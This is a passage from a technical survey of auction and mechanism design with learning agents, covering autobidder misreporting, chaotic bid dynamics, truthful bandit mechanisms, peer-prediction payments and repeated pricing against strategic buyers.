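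Another response is to relax the definition. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that the original test compares the worst outcome of an honest report with the best outcome of a false one. They propose comparing the two reports' worst outcomes for a cautious advertiser, or their best outcomes for an optimistic one. In the four-slot example, neither type of advertiser would gain by reporting 10, because the honest report and the false one have the same worst outcome, 2.1, and the same best outcome, 72.1.

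Liaw and Zhu prove that the second-price auction meets both of their definitions when advertisers report a target cost per sale. The proof covers any number of advertisers if autobidders can bid freely on each slot, but only two advertisers if autobidders must bid uniformly. It does not cover budgets. It also does not show which equilibrium the autobidders will reach, so an advertiser that is neither cautious nor optimistic in this sense may still have a reason to lie.

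### Misreporting to an agent that learns

The autobidders discussed so far know enough to reach an equilibrium at once. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that start with no experience and learn by a no-regret method. Each user tells its agent what an item is worth, and the agents then bid against each other many times. Each agent maximises value minus payment, with no budget or spending target.

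When two learning agents bid in a second-price auction for users who report values of 1 and 0.5, the agent with the higher value soon wins every time. All its bids above 0.5 then earn the same, so it spreads its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1. The other agent earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it never learns to bid its full value of 0.5. In simulations, the average price was only about 0.27.

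A user can exploit this by misreporting its value to its agent. If its true value is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.5, it always loses when it reports honestly. If it tells its agent that the item is worth 1, it always wins, pays 0.27 on average and gains about 0.13 per auction. According to Kolumbus and Nisan, earlier work found that the weaker agent learns to bid its full value if all the agents first spend a long time bidding at random, because it then sometimes wins.

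The first-price auction gives the opposite result. Kolumbus and Nisan consider learners that rarely choose actions that have done badly. If the bids of two such agents converge to a stable distribution, the agent with the higher value almost always wins and pays close to the other's value. For the users, this outcome resembles a second-price auction with truthful bidders, so neither gains by misleading its agent. Simulations suggest that this may hold even without assuming convergence.

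The result does not extend to first-price auctions for several slots. In simulations with two bidders of equal value and two slots, one getting half as many clicks as the other, users gained by misreporting their values. At the equilibrium between the users, one exaggerated its value as much as possible and the other understated its value somewhat. The auctioneer's share of the total value fell to 11 per cent, from 31 per cent when both were honest.

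*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can also be tempted to give their own agents false reports outside auctions. An agent learns to respond well to its rivals' behaviour, but it does not consider how its own behaviour will change what they learn. Its user can anticipate this and use a false report to commit the agent to a different strategy.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If both firms report their costs honestly to their agents, each agent settles on an output of 1/6, and each firm earns a profit of 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent raises output to 1/4. The rival's agent responds by cutting output to 1/8, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to understate its cost. When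 both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

### From cycles to chaos

The results on advertisers' reports mostly assume that the autobidders settle. Paes Leme and colleagues studied whether they do when each has a return-on-spend target and bids uniformly in second-price auctions. If values are scaled so that the target is one dollar of value per dollar spent, an autobidder's slack is the value it wins minus what it pays. The autobidder raises its multiplier at a rate equal to its slack, and lowers it when the slack is negative:

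dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m),

where mᵢ is autobidder i's multiplier and Uᵢ(m) is its slack when m is the list of everyone's multipliers. The slots and their values stay the same throughout.

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two such autobidders always converge to an equilibrium, though there may be several, and which one they reach can depend on where they start. They also constructed a market with three autobidders that cycles. Suppose A's bids set B's prices, B's set C's, and C's set A's. If A raises its multiplier, B pays more and lowers its own. C then pays less and raises its multiplier, so A pays more and lowers its own. Other constructions produced quasi-periodic motion, which combines several frequencies and never exactly repeats, but is still fairly predictable.

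The advertisers' limits hold on average even if the multipliers never settle. Because a multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, the total slack over any period equals the change in the multiplier. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 3, the autobidder can't overspend by more than 3 in total, so its average overspending goes to zero over time.

In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) found less predictable behaviour under the same rule. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so long-run prediction fails even though nothing happens by chance. They constructed a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known to be chaotic. Three multipliers represent the circuit's two voltages and one current.

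The main difficulty is that a higher multiplier raises other bidders' prices and so pushes their multipliers down, whereas in the circuit an increase in one quantity can push another up as well as down. An added helper autobidder solves this by keeping its multiplier h close to 3 − m, where m is the multiplier it mirrors. The values and minimum prices of the items it bids for make its slack equal to λ(3 − m − h), so h rises when it is below 3 − m and falls when it is above. A larger λ keeps h closer to 3 − m. When m rises, h falls, and any autobidder whose prices depend on h pays less and raises its multiplier. A range of items with suitably chosen minimum prices plays the role of the circuit's one non-linear component.

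Anagnostides and colleagues proved that autobidders can imitate this circuit, and a broad class of other systems, with rates of change that match to within any chosen error. This does not by itself prove that the imitation is chaotic, because small errors in the rates can add up to different long-run behaviour. The evidence for chaos in the imitation is numerical. In simulations, small differences grew at a rate of about 0.142, doubling roughly every five units of the model's time. Anagnostides and colleagues also checked numerically a geometric condition that an earlier computer-assisted proof had used to establish chaos in the original circuit, but without that proof's rigorous control of rounding errors.

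There is a full proof of chaos in a much simpler market, where two autobidders that adjust in discrete steps compete for two items. Each has a different favourite item, which it values at v, and values the other item at 1. If both start with the same multiplier m, each wins its favourite and pays the other autobidder's bid, m, so its slack is v − m. Each then multiplies m by exp(η(v − m)), where η is the learning rate.

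With v = 2 and η = 0.9, the multipliers converge to 2. With η = ln 3 (about 1.1), they can alternate between 1 and 3. Once η reaches ln 5 (about 1.61), some starting points produce a cycle of length three. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a system of this kind with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle.

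This chaos requires large steps and identical starting multipliers. It also disappears if autobidders never use multipliers below 1, which would be sensible here because lower ones are never better and sometimes worse. The multipliers then settle into a cycle of length two. The construction based on Chua's circuit needs neither large steps nor low multipliers, but it needs a very particular set of items and minimum prices. Both results show that chaotic markets can exist, but not how common they are or whether any live advertising market is chaotic.

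Chaos reduces average welfare and revenue in some markets but not in others. In simulations of the two-item market with v = 2, both stayed at their equilibrium level of 4. In another market, where a single autobidder faced fixed minimum prices, both fell well below their equilibrium levels when the steps were large enough to cause chaos.

### A welfare bound that does not need convergence

Performance guarantees for these markets usually concern liquid welfare, which counts the value an advertiser receives only up to what it could pay. If advertiser k has a budget of Bₖ and wins slots with a total value of Vₖ, then

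liquid welfare = Σₖ min(Bₖ, Vₖ).

In the four-slot example, liquid welfare is 20 + 49 = 69 whether advertiser 1 receives 42.1 or 72.1. A guarantee on liquid welfare therefore doesn't protect an advertiser from the worse outcome.

Gaitonde and colleagues study budget-limited autobidders that use a simple learning rule. Each autobidder's target spend per round is its budget divided by the number of rounds. It lowers its multiplier after spending more than the target in a round and raises it, to at most 1, after spending less. If every autobidder follows this rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half the best possible, minus a term that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The guarantee holds even if the multipliers do not converge, and it applies to first-price auctions, second-price auctions and the generalised second-price auction, which sells several slots at once.

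A sketch for second-price auctions with one slot explains the factor of one half. While an autobidder's multiplier is below 1, its adjustments keep its average spending close to the target rate. It never pays more than a slot is worth, so the value it receives is at least its target spending, which is the most that liquid welfare could count for it over those rounds. When its multiplier is 1, it bids its full value. If it then loses a slot that the best allocation would have given it, the winner must have paid at least that value. Liquid welfare therefore falls short of the best possible by at most the platform's revenue. Revenue cannot exceed liquid welfare, because nobody pays more than its budget or the value it receives. The shortfall is then at most liquid welfare, so liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible.

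Low regret alone can guarantee a share of the best possible welfare in a first-price auction without budgets. Gaitonde and colleagues show that with budgets it guarantees no fixed share of liquid welfare, so the bound depends on the particular way these autobidders learn. The bound allows advertisers' values to be correlated with one another but assumes that they come from the same probability distribution in every round, so it does not cover a lasting change in demand.

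*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extended the bound of one half to autobidders that also have return-on-spend targets. The result covers single-item auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays an amount between the two highest bids. The learning rules in both papers are closely related to the one that can produce cycles and chaos.

No better general bound is possible for second-price auctions, even at equilibrium. In the two-item market, let v be 10 and suppose the multipliers are 10.5 and 1. The first autobidder wins both items, paying 1 for its favourite and 10 for the other. It pays 11 for items worth 11 to it, which just meets its target. To win its favourite, the second would have to pay 10.5 for an item worth 10 to it, which would break its target. Welfare is 11, whereas giving each autobidder its favourite would produce 20.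 As v grows, the ratio of the first figure to the second approaches one half.

The learning rule also gives individual advertisers some protection. If rivals' bids come from the same distribution in every round, an advertiser's average regret relative to the best fixed multiplier goes to zero. No method can guarantee this if rivals' bids can change in any way, because the choice between spending the budget now and saving it for cheaper slots later then depends on bids that can't be predicted. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, average regret still shrank towards zero when all autobidders were learning at once. Adam, another common learning method, gave individual advertisers lower regret but produced less liquid welfare.

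These guarantees take the reported budgets as given. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a result by Yiding Feng, Brendan Lucier and Aleksandrs Slivkins for first-price auctions in which advertisers choose their reported budgets strategically. At equilibrium, welfare is still at least a quarter of the best possible.

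## What truthfulness costs a mechanism that is still learning

Autobidders learn while the auction's rules stay the same, but many platforms also need to learn. A search engine that charges per click has to learn how often users click on each ad, and a marketplace for AI agents has to learn which agents finish their jobs. What the platform learns changes who wins, so agents may take its learning into account when they bid.

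*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies a simple version of this problem. Each advertiser has one ad and a private value for a click, and submits a single bid. In each of T rounds, the platform shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks. Advertisers pay after the last round. At the start, nobody knows how often users click on each ad or has a prior distribution over those rates. The platform wants to maximise welfare, defined as the total value of the clicks.

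If the platform could trust the bids, it would face a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. In each round the gambler either explores, by trying a machine to learn its odds, or exploits, by playing the machine that looks best so far. The platform's regret is the welfare it loses compared with always showing the ad whose click rate times value is highest. Good bandit algorithms keep this regret to the order of √T over T rounds.

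Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins also want honest bidding to be a dominant strategy for every pattern of clicks users might produce. An advertiser can then bid honestly without estimating click rates or tolerating risk, and it won't regret doing so. Honest bidding remains best even if click rates change midway.

### Payments that depend on clicks nobody saw

Suppose A bids 6 per click and B bids 4, and there are two rounds. The platform shows the higher bidder's ad in round 1. If the user clicks, it shows the same ad in round 2, and otherwise it shows the other bidder's ad. Users would click A's ad in both rounds, so A gets two clicks.

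A's payment should depend on how many clicks it would have received with a lower bid. If A had bid less than 4, the platform would have shown B's ad first. If the user had clicked that ad, B would have kept both rounds and A would have received no clicks. A should then pay 8 for its two clicks, so that outbidding B is worthwhile only if A values a click at more than 4. If the user had not clicked B's ad, A would have been given round 2 however low its bid. Its higher bid would then have gained it one extra click, so it should pay 4. The platform cannot tell which charge is right because it never showed B's ad.

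Charging 6 as a compromise still rewards some dishonest bids. If the user would not have clicked B's ad, an advertiser that values a click at 5 gains 4 by bidding honestly but 5 by bidding below B. If the user would have clicked it, an advertiser that values a click at 3.5 gains nothing by bidding honestly but 1 by outbidding B.

In general, let Cᵢ(x) be the number of clicks agent i would get by bidding x, with the other bids and the users' behaviour fixed. If agents that win nothing pay nothing, the only payment that makes an honest bid of b optimal is

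b·Cᵢ(b) − ∫ Cᵢ(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = b.

In an ordinary auction, the platform can compute the integral by rerunning its rule with lower bids. To do the same, a platform that learns from clicks would need to know how users would have responded to ads it did not show.

The two-round rule also fails if users would click neither ad in round 1 but either ad in round 2. The higher bidder gets round 1, which brings no click, and loses round 2, so A can get a click only by bidding less than B. No payment can make honest bidding optimal in that case. Babaioff and colleagues prove that in a truthful mechanism, an agent must never lose a round by raising its bid, whatever the clicks.

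### Learning only when bids do not matter

Their main theorem covers two agents and a deterministic rule that is scale-free, meaning that multiplying both bids by the same number changes nothing. Call a round influential if the click in it can affect which ad the platform shows later. Truthful payments exist only if the choice of ad in every influential round ignores the bids. This condition is called exploration separation. Together with the requirement that a higher bid never loses a round, it is also sufficient. (The theorem assumes that honest agents never lose by taking part and that the platform never pays them. It also excludes some rules that depend on exact ties.)

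To see why, suppose the choice in some influential round does depend on the bids. For some pair of bids, the platform shows B's ad in that round, and the user's response determines whether A gets a later round. Since only the ratio of the bids matters, A can take the influential round by raising its bid far enough. A's payment then depends on the clicks it would have had at lower bids, and therefore on whether the user would have clicked B's ad. But the platform showed A's ad instead, so it can't observe that response and can't tell which payment is correct.

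Raising A's bid never makes it lose a round it would otherwise have won, so the missing click shifts A's later clicks in the same direction at every lower bid. The differences at those bids therefore cannot cancel out.

The platform therefore has to learn in rounds where it cannot favour the higher bidder. Suppose it spends N of its T rounds on this. If a click is worth twice as much to one advertiser as to the other, many of these rounds go to the wrong ad, and the loss is proportional to N. Afterwards the estimated click rates are still off by about 1/√N, so the platform may choose an ad that is worse by about that much in every remaining round, losing about T/√N in total. The two losses balance when N is about T^(2/3), and their sum is then of the same order.

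With a million rounds, N is 10,000 and each loss is about 10,000, ignoring constants, while the best bandit algorithms lose about 1,000. Those algorithms do better because they keep learning from every round. They soon stop showing much worse ads, and confusing two nearly equal ads adds little to the loss. Babaioff and colleagues prove that every exploration-separated rule has a loss of at least order T^(2/3) in the worst case.

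A simple mechanism comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. It first shows each ad equally often, for free, for a number of rounds fixed in advance. It then multiplies each advertiser's clicks by its bid and gives all the remaining rounds to the advertiser with the highest score. Suppose A bids 6 and got 40 clicks in the free rounds, while B bids 4 and got 50. A wins by 240 to 200 and pays 200/40, or 5, for each later click. As in a second-price auction, A's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

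However, the mechanism does not use any clicks after the free rounds. If users tire of A's ad halfway through, honest bidding is still optimal, but the platform goes on showing the ad. The performance bound no longer holds, because it assumes constant click rates. The platform could schedule new free rounds at fixed times, but it would have to pay for exploration again each time.

With three or more agents, the lower bound requires the further assumption that changing one agent's bid cannot move a round from one of the other agents to another. When Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins revised their paper in 2013, they did not know whether rules that violate this assumption could do better.

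### Honesty on average

Picking at random among exploration-separated rules does not help either. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) proposes randomizing the bids instead. The mechanism usually runs the learning rule on the real bids, but with a small probability μ it replaces an agent's bid with a random lower one. The agent always pays its original bid for each click it gets. If the mechanism lowered its bid, the agent also receives a rebate of 1/μ times that payment.

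In the two-round example, let μ be 1/100. In 99 cases out of 100, A's bid stays at 6 and A pays 12 for two clicks. Otherwise the mechanism draws a new bid between 0 and 6. With probability 1/3 the new bid is above 4, and A still gets two clicks but also receives a rebate of 1,200. With probability 2/3 it is below 4, so the platform shows B's ad first. If the user clicks on it, A gets nothing. If not, A gets one click and a rebate of 600.

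A's rebate therefore averages 8 if the user would not have clicked B's ad and 4 if the user would have. After the rebate, A pays about 4 on average in the first case and about 8 in the second, which are the amounts needed for truthful reporting. The platform occasionally shows B's ad and observes the response, so it does not have to guess whether the user would have clicked it.

Lowering bids changes the rule slightly, so the rebates have to suit the changed rule. The mechanism does this by lowering an already lowered bid again with the same probability μ.

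The method also needs a learning rule under which a higher bid never reduces an agent's clicks, whatever users click. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, has this property only on average over users' clicks. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed a rule that always has it. The rule keeps a high and a low estimate of each ad's value, and drops an ad once its high estimate falls below another ad's low one. Combined with the random payments, the rule achieves regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Bidding honestly is optimal for every pattern of clicks, but only on average over the mechanism's random draws.

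Truthfulness here comes with extreme variation in payments. To obtain their regret bound, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins set μ to 1/T. With a million rounds, an honest advertiser almost always pays exactly what its clicks are worth to it and gains nothing, but with a probability of one in a million it may receive almost a million times their value. It never loses by taking part, but a risk-averse advertiser might prefer to bid less and keep a small, certain gain. A learning agent would probably never receive this rebate, so the mechanism would look to it like one in which winners pay their own bids, and it would learn to bid below its value.

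A larger μ makes the payments less extreme. If two advertisers have values of at most 1, setting μ to 1/1,000 lowers welfare by at most 2,000 over a million rounds and caps the net payment to an advertiser at 999 times the value of its clicks. The platform may still lose money in a single run, though gains and losses would average out over many independent auctions. According to Babaioff and colleagues, Christopher Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan later proved that no general method offers a better trade-off for all learning rules at once. A method tailored to one rule might still improve on it.

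### Counting only the large losses

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) presents a mechanism with no random payments in which honesty is optimal for every pattern of clicks. Its result only appears to contradict the lower bound, because the paper measures Δ-regret, which ignores the loss in any round where the chosen ad is within Δ of the best one. The designer picks Δ in advance.

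The mechanism itself respects exploration separation. It shows the ads in turn for a fixed number of free rounds, then gives all the remaining rounds to one winner. With K advertisers and values of at most v, the number of free rounds is

8Kv² ln T/Δ².

For a fixed Δ, this grows only with the logarithm of T. With two advertisers, values of at most 1 and a million rounds, a Δ of 0.1 requires about 22,000 free rounds. The uncounted losses afterwards can reach almost 0.1 per round, or nearly 100,000 in total. A Δ of 0.01 would limit them to 10,000 but require 2.2 million free rounds, more than the million available.

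Padmanabhan and colleagues reply that the lower bound relies on ads whose worth differs by an amount that shrinks as T grows, which they consider rare. If the best ad is better than the others by at least Δ, their measure is the same as ordinary regret and the logarithmic bound is a real gain, but relying on it is risky if the gap may be smaller. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins proved that if an exploration-separated rule keeps its worst-case regret below T raised to some fixed power less than 1, its regret must also grow as a power of T when the ads are well separated. To get logarithmic regret for well-separated ads, a designer must therefore accept regret almost proportional to T in some cases where the ads are closer in worth.

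Ordinary regret can be logarithmic in other problems. In *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025), an agent's private information is a context that affects how well each option suits the agent. If there are two possible contexts and the same option is best for both, the truthful mechanism's regret grows only logarithmically in T.

### When the platform knows the odds

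In the two-round example, suppose the platform knew that users click B's ad half the time. It could then charge A 6, the average of the two possible payments, without needing the missing observation. Honesty would be optimal on average, though an advertiser might regret it after seeing the clicks.

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to settings where agents keep receiving new private information. The mechanism is given the probabilities with which each agent's type changes, but not the type itself. In every period it collects reports, chooses the action with the highest expected welfare from then on, and charges each agent for the expected harm its presence does to the others.

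Suppose a machine is available for two days. A day on it is worth 4 to B. To A, a day is worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and A will privately learn which after using the machine for one day. Giving B both days produces 8. Giving A the first day produces 5 on average, and the second day then produces 10 if A reports a high value or 4 from B if it doesn't, for an expected total of 12. The mechanism therefore gives A the first day and charges it 4, the value of the day B loses. If A then reports 10, it keeps the machine for the second day and pays another 4. A would lose 4 by falsely reporting 10 and forgo a gain of 6 by falsely reporting 0. A's expected gain over both days is 4, which equals the amount it adds to expected welfare.

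Bergemann and Välimäki prove that each agent does best by being honest and continuing to participate, whatever has happened so far, provided the others are honest. Exploration causes no more loss than the best plan requires, but that plan depends on the assumed probabilities. If the chance of a high value were actually one in ten, letting A go first would lower expected welfare from 8 to 5.6. A would also expect to lose 2.4 by taking part, so it would stay out if it knew the true odds.

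The mechanism has two further limits. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) points out that it assumes private values, meaning that an agent's gain depends only on its own type and the outcome. This assumption would fail if a coding agent's costs depended on flaws in a plan that only the planning agent knew about. The payments also need not balance. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) examines how the budget in trade between one buyer and one seller depends on how their private information changes.

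### Learning what keeps agents honest

A second-price auction is truthful even if the platform knows nothing about the bidders, so a seller can safely experiment with its other features. In other problems, the payments that make honesty optimal depend on what agents believe about one another. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that has to learn these beliefs. If the platform gets them wrong, agents may start to lie, which also corrupts the data it learns from.

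In one example, two agents label images that are equally likely to show a cat or a tiger. Looking at an image costs an agent 0.1, and each agent sees the right animal 90 per cent of the time. The platform doesn't know the right answers, so it compares the two reports. Each agent gains 1 if the reports agree and loses 1 if they don't. If both agents look and report honestly, they agree 82 per cent of the time, and each earns 0.64 on average, or 0.54 after the cost of looking. An agent that guesses without looking earns nothing on average, and one that reports the opposite of what it saw loses 0.74, including the cost of looking.

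The platform can make the payments much smaller. If the agents are right 90 per cent of the time, a reward and penalty of 5/32 give an honest agent 0.1 on average, which just covers its cost of looking. But if they are right only 80 per cent of the time, they agree less often and earn about 0.056, which is less than that cost. With payments of 1, an honest agent would still gain 0.26 after the cost, and honesty remains optimal as long as both agents have the same accuracy and it is at least about 66 per cent. The larger payments protect the platform when it doesn't know how accurate the agents are, but at 90 per cent accuracy they are more than six times the minimum needed.

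Han and colleagues reduce this insurance as the platform learns. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. It first buys correct labels from an outside expert and rewards agents for matching them. This elicits honest reports if the agents are sufficiently more likely to see the right label than to mistake another for it.
2. It uses the reports to estimate how well each agent's observation predicts another's, and calculates how far off the estimate could be.
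3. It chooses payments that keep honesty optimal for every set of probabilities within that distance. To do so, it makes the expected reward for honesty exceed the minimum by a safety margin.
4. It keeps these payments for a block of rounds, then makes a new estimate from all the reports so far. Each block is twice as long as the one before.

The extra cost per round is roughly proportional to the possible error, which halves when the amount of data quadruples. Over T rounds, the platform therefore overpays N agents by a total of order N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No mechanism that keeps agents honest with high probability can do better in the worst case. Two groups of agents can be so alike that the platform cannot tell them apart with little data, even though the cheapest payments for one would make the other dishonest or unwilling to work. The platform has to pay a safety margin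 until it can distinguish them.

Regret here means overpayment, so it is not directly comparable with the welfare lost in the advertising problem. Information is also easier to get, because as long as agents are honest, every round produces useful reports whatever the payments are, whereas an advertising platform learns only about the ad it shows.

In theory, the first phase needs very few correct labels, and the number grows with log log T. But in a simulation with three agents, three labels and a million images, the first phase took about 100,000 images. Each correct label cost 3 and each agent's look at an image cost 0.3, so the labels cost about 300,000, a third of the agents' own costs over the whole run. In 1,000 runs, Han and colleagues found no case in which lying or laziness would have paid an agent more. However, the simulated agents were always honest, so the runs tested the payments,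 not how agents would respond to them.

Honesty in this mechanism is a Nash equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. In the cat and tiger example, two agents that always report "cat" without looking would each receive 5/32 at no cost, which is more than honest work earns them. Neither would gain by changing alone. The first phase makes this outcome less likely by starting the agents off honest.

The proof also assumes that agents care only about their reward in the current round. *Learning to Lead* (2025) drops that assumption for a principal facing a single agent, which may hide information now to influence later terms.

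## Why agents hold back when the rules adjust to what they reveal

When a platform changes its terms in response to what agents do, an agent that looks ahead may hide information now to get better terms later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) gives the example of a worker who is more able than the manager knows. If the worker shows it, the manager may assign more work or cut the rate of pay, so the worker prefers to look average. An AI agent that can do jobs cheaply has the same reason to hide its costs from a platform that bases next month's pay on this month's results. The truthful bandit mechanisms avoid this problem because each advertiser bids only once, but many platforms deal with the same agents repeatedly.

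### A buyer that meets the same seller twice

Suppose a buyer wants an hour of computing time today and another tomorrow. Both hours are worth 8 to the buyer or both are worth 4, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The seller has no costs and sets a price each day. If the buyer accepts a price above 4 today, the seller concludes that the value is 8 and charges 8 tomorrow. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the value is 4 and charges 4.

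Let d be the weight the buyer puts on tomorrow's gains, from 0 if it ignores them to 1 if they count as much as today's. A buyer with a value of 8 that accepts a price p gains 8 − p today and nothing tomorrow. If it refuses, it gains nothing today and 4 tomorrow, which is worth 4d to it now. It therefore accepts only if

p ≤ 8 − 4d.

A buyer that ignores the future accepts any price up to 8, and one with d = 1/2 accepts up to 6. A fully patient buyer refuses any price above 4.

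The seller can learn the buyer's value by charging 8 − 4d today. A buyer with a value of 8 then pays 8 − 4d today and 8 tomorrow, while one with a value of 4 buys only tomorrow, for 4. Revenue averages 10 − 2d. Charging 4 on both days would bring in 8 without revealing the buyer's value, so learning raises average revenue by 2 if the buyer ignores the future (d = 0) and by nothing if the buyer is fully patient (d = 1). Learning also lowers average welfare from 12 to 10, because a buyer with a value of 4 doesn't buy today.

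### Learning prices from a buyer that looks ahead

Many auctions for online ads have only one bidder. The seller's minimum price is then a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the seller may make thousands of such offers a day to the same buyer. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) explains why the seller can't learn the best price with an ordinary no-regret method. Suppose a slot is worth 0.8 to a buyer that accepts only prices below 0.1. Higher prices earn nothing, so the method soon stops offering them. The seller's regret is low because no fixed price would have earned much more given those refusals, but the seller receives less than an eighth of what the slot is worth to the buyer.

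Amin and colleagues measure strategic regret, the revenue the seller loses compared with charging the best fixed price to a buyer that accepts whenever the price is below its value. The seller announces its pricing method in advance, and the buyer does whatever is best for itself over all the rounds.

The result depends on the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights it puts on all the rounds. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the horizon never exceeds 100. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, its horizon is the number of rounds, T. With values between 0 and 1, Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing method there is a buyer against which strategic regret is at least a twelfth of the horizon. Over a million rounds, this lower bound is about 8 for the buyer that discounts and about 83,000 for the one that doesn't. Average strategic regret can go to zero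 only if the buyer discounts the future enough for its horizon to grow more slowly than T.

The proof turns the repeated sale into a single one. For any pricing method and a buyer that doesn't discount, it constructs a truthful mechanism, as in the revelation principle. The buyer reports its value, and the mechanism computes the best responses for that value over all the rounds but carries out only one round, chosen at random. The seller's expected revenue from this single sale equals its average revenue per round from the repeated one. But in a single truthful sale, the seller cannot collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer. It has to leave some buyers information rents or lose some sales. For a buyer that discounts, the same argument works if the chance of choosing each round is proportional to that round's discount weight.

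When the buyer discounts future gains, simple methods work. Amin and colleagues propose one that starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and never raises it. With 10,000 rounds the cut is about 1 per cent, so the buyer must refuse about 70 times to halve the price. Buying doesn't lead to a higher price later, and a buyer who waits for a much lower price goes without for a long time. For a given discount rate, strategic regret grows at most in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds.

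Part of this regret comes from lowering the price so slowly, which loses revenue even if the buyer is honest. A binary search is much faster, but a buyer can mislead it with a single refusal. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) solves this with an algorithm that repeats a refused price for several rounds before lowering it.

For example, suppose a slot is worth 8 to the buyer in each round and the seller asks for 6. If the buyer accepts, the price rises to 8 for good, so the buyer gains 2 in all. If it keeps refusing, the price eventually falls to 4 for good. Each round counts for 90 per cent of the one before. If one refusal were enough to lower the price, refusing would be worth 36 to the buyer. If the seller keeps asking for 6 for 29 rounds before lowering the price, refusing is worth only about 1.9, so the buyer accepts.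 If each round counted for 99 per cent of the one before, the seller would have to keep asking for 6 for 528 rounds to make the buyer accept.

For a fixed discount rate, this approach reduces the growth of strategic regret to the order of log T times log log T. Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, reduces it to log log T with prices that never fall, so a refusal can at most delay a price rise. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000, log T times log log T is about 36, and log log T is less than 3. No method that offers one price per round can improve on log log T, even against an honest buyer.

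A seller can do better by offering the buyer two options in each round, as *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) shows. Suppose the seller already knows that the buyer's value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It offers the item for certain at 0.42, or an 80 per cent chance of getting it for 0.32, paid whether or not the buyer gets it. A buyer with a value of 0.55 gains 0.13 from the first option and 0.12 on average from the second, while one with a value of 0.45 gains 0.03 from the first and 0.04 on average from the second. The choice shows whether the value is above or below 0.5, and the seller makes a certain or probable sale in either case. The seller repeats the menu until a false choice would cost the buyer more than it could gain later, and permanently stops selling if the buyer switches options before then.

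With these menus, strategic regret stays below a fixed multiple of the buyer's horizon, however many rounds there are. Zuo also proves that no menu can do fundamentally better, so a patient buyer is as much of an obstacle as before. Asking the buyer for its value at the start would not help either. For a single buyer with a fixed value, a seller that only watches the buyer's choices can match any truthful mechanism that lets the buyer leave at any time, and vice versa.

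Sellers can learn more when there are many buyers. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) shows that a seller can learn a good minimum price for an auction if no bidder takes part in a large share of the rounds, or if bidders are somewhat impatient. The method limits how much information each bidder receives about the others' bids.

### What a promise is worth

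All these methods assume that the seller keeps to its announced pricing method, even after learning enough to profit from changing it. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) calculates what this commitment is worth. In its model, a seller offers a buyer one fresh fish a day for n days. The buyer's value for a fish is the same every day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither side discounts the future.

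If the seller can commit to all its prices, it charges 1/2 every day and earns n/4 on average over n days, or 2,500 over 10,000 days. But if it cannot commit at all, its total revenue stays below a constant however long the game lasts. The buyer knows that accepting a high price would lead to high prices on all the remaining days, so the seller has to charge almost nothing until the last few days.

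The seller can recover some of the revenue even if it can promise only never to raise the price after a purchase. In one equilibrium, it earns about √(n/2) over n days, or 71 over 10,000 days. The buyer no longer risks a higher price by buying, but still has a reason to wait because the seller may lower the price.

Being able to commit never hurts the seller, since it can always promise to do what it would have done anyway. But its best promise may be not to adapt. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, prove that if buyer and seller are equally patient and the seller knows the distribution of values, the seller can do no better than charge the same price in every round. The proof treats the repeated sale as a single one. Average revenue per round cannot exceed the revenue from the best single sale, and a constant price achieves that. A constant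 price also gives the buyer no reason to refuse a good offer. Prices that respond to the buyer's choices do earn more in some cases, such as when the buyer is less patient than the seller.

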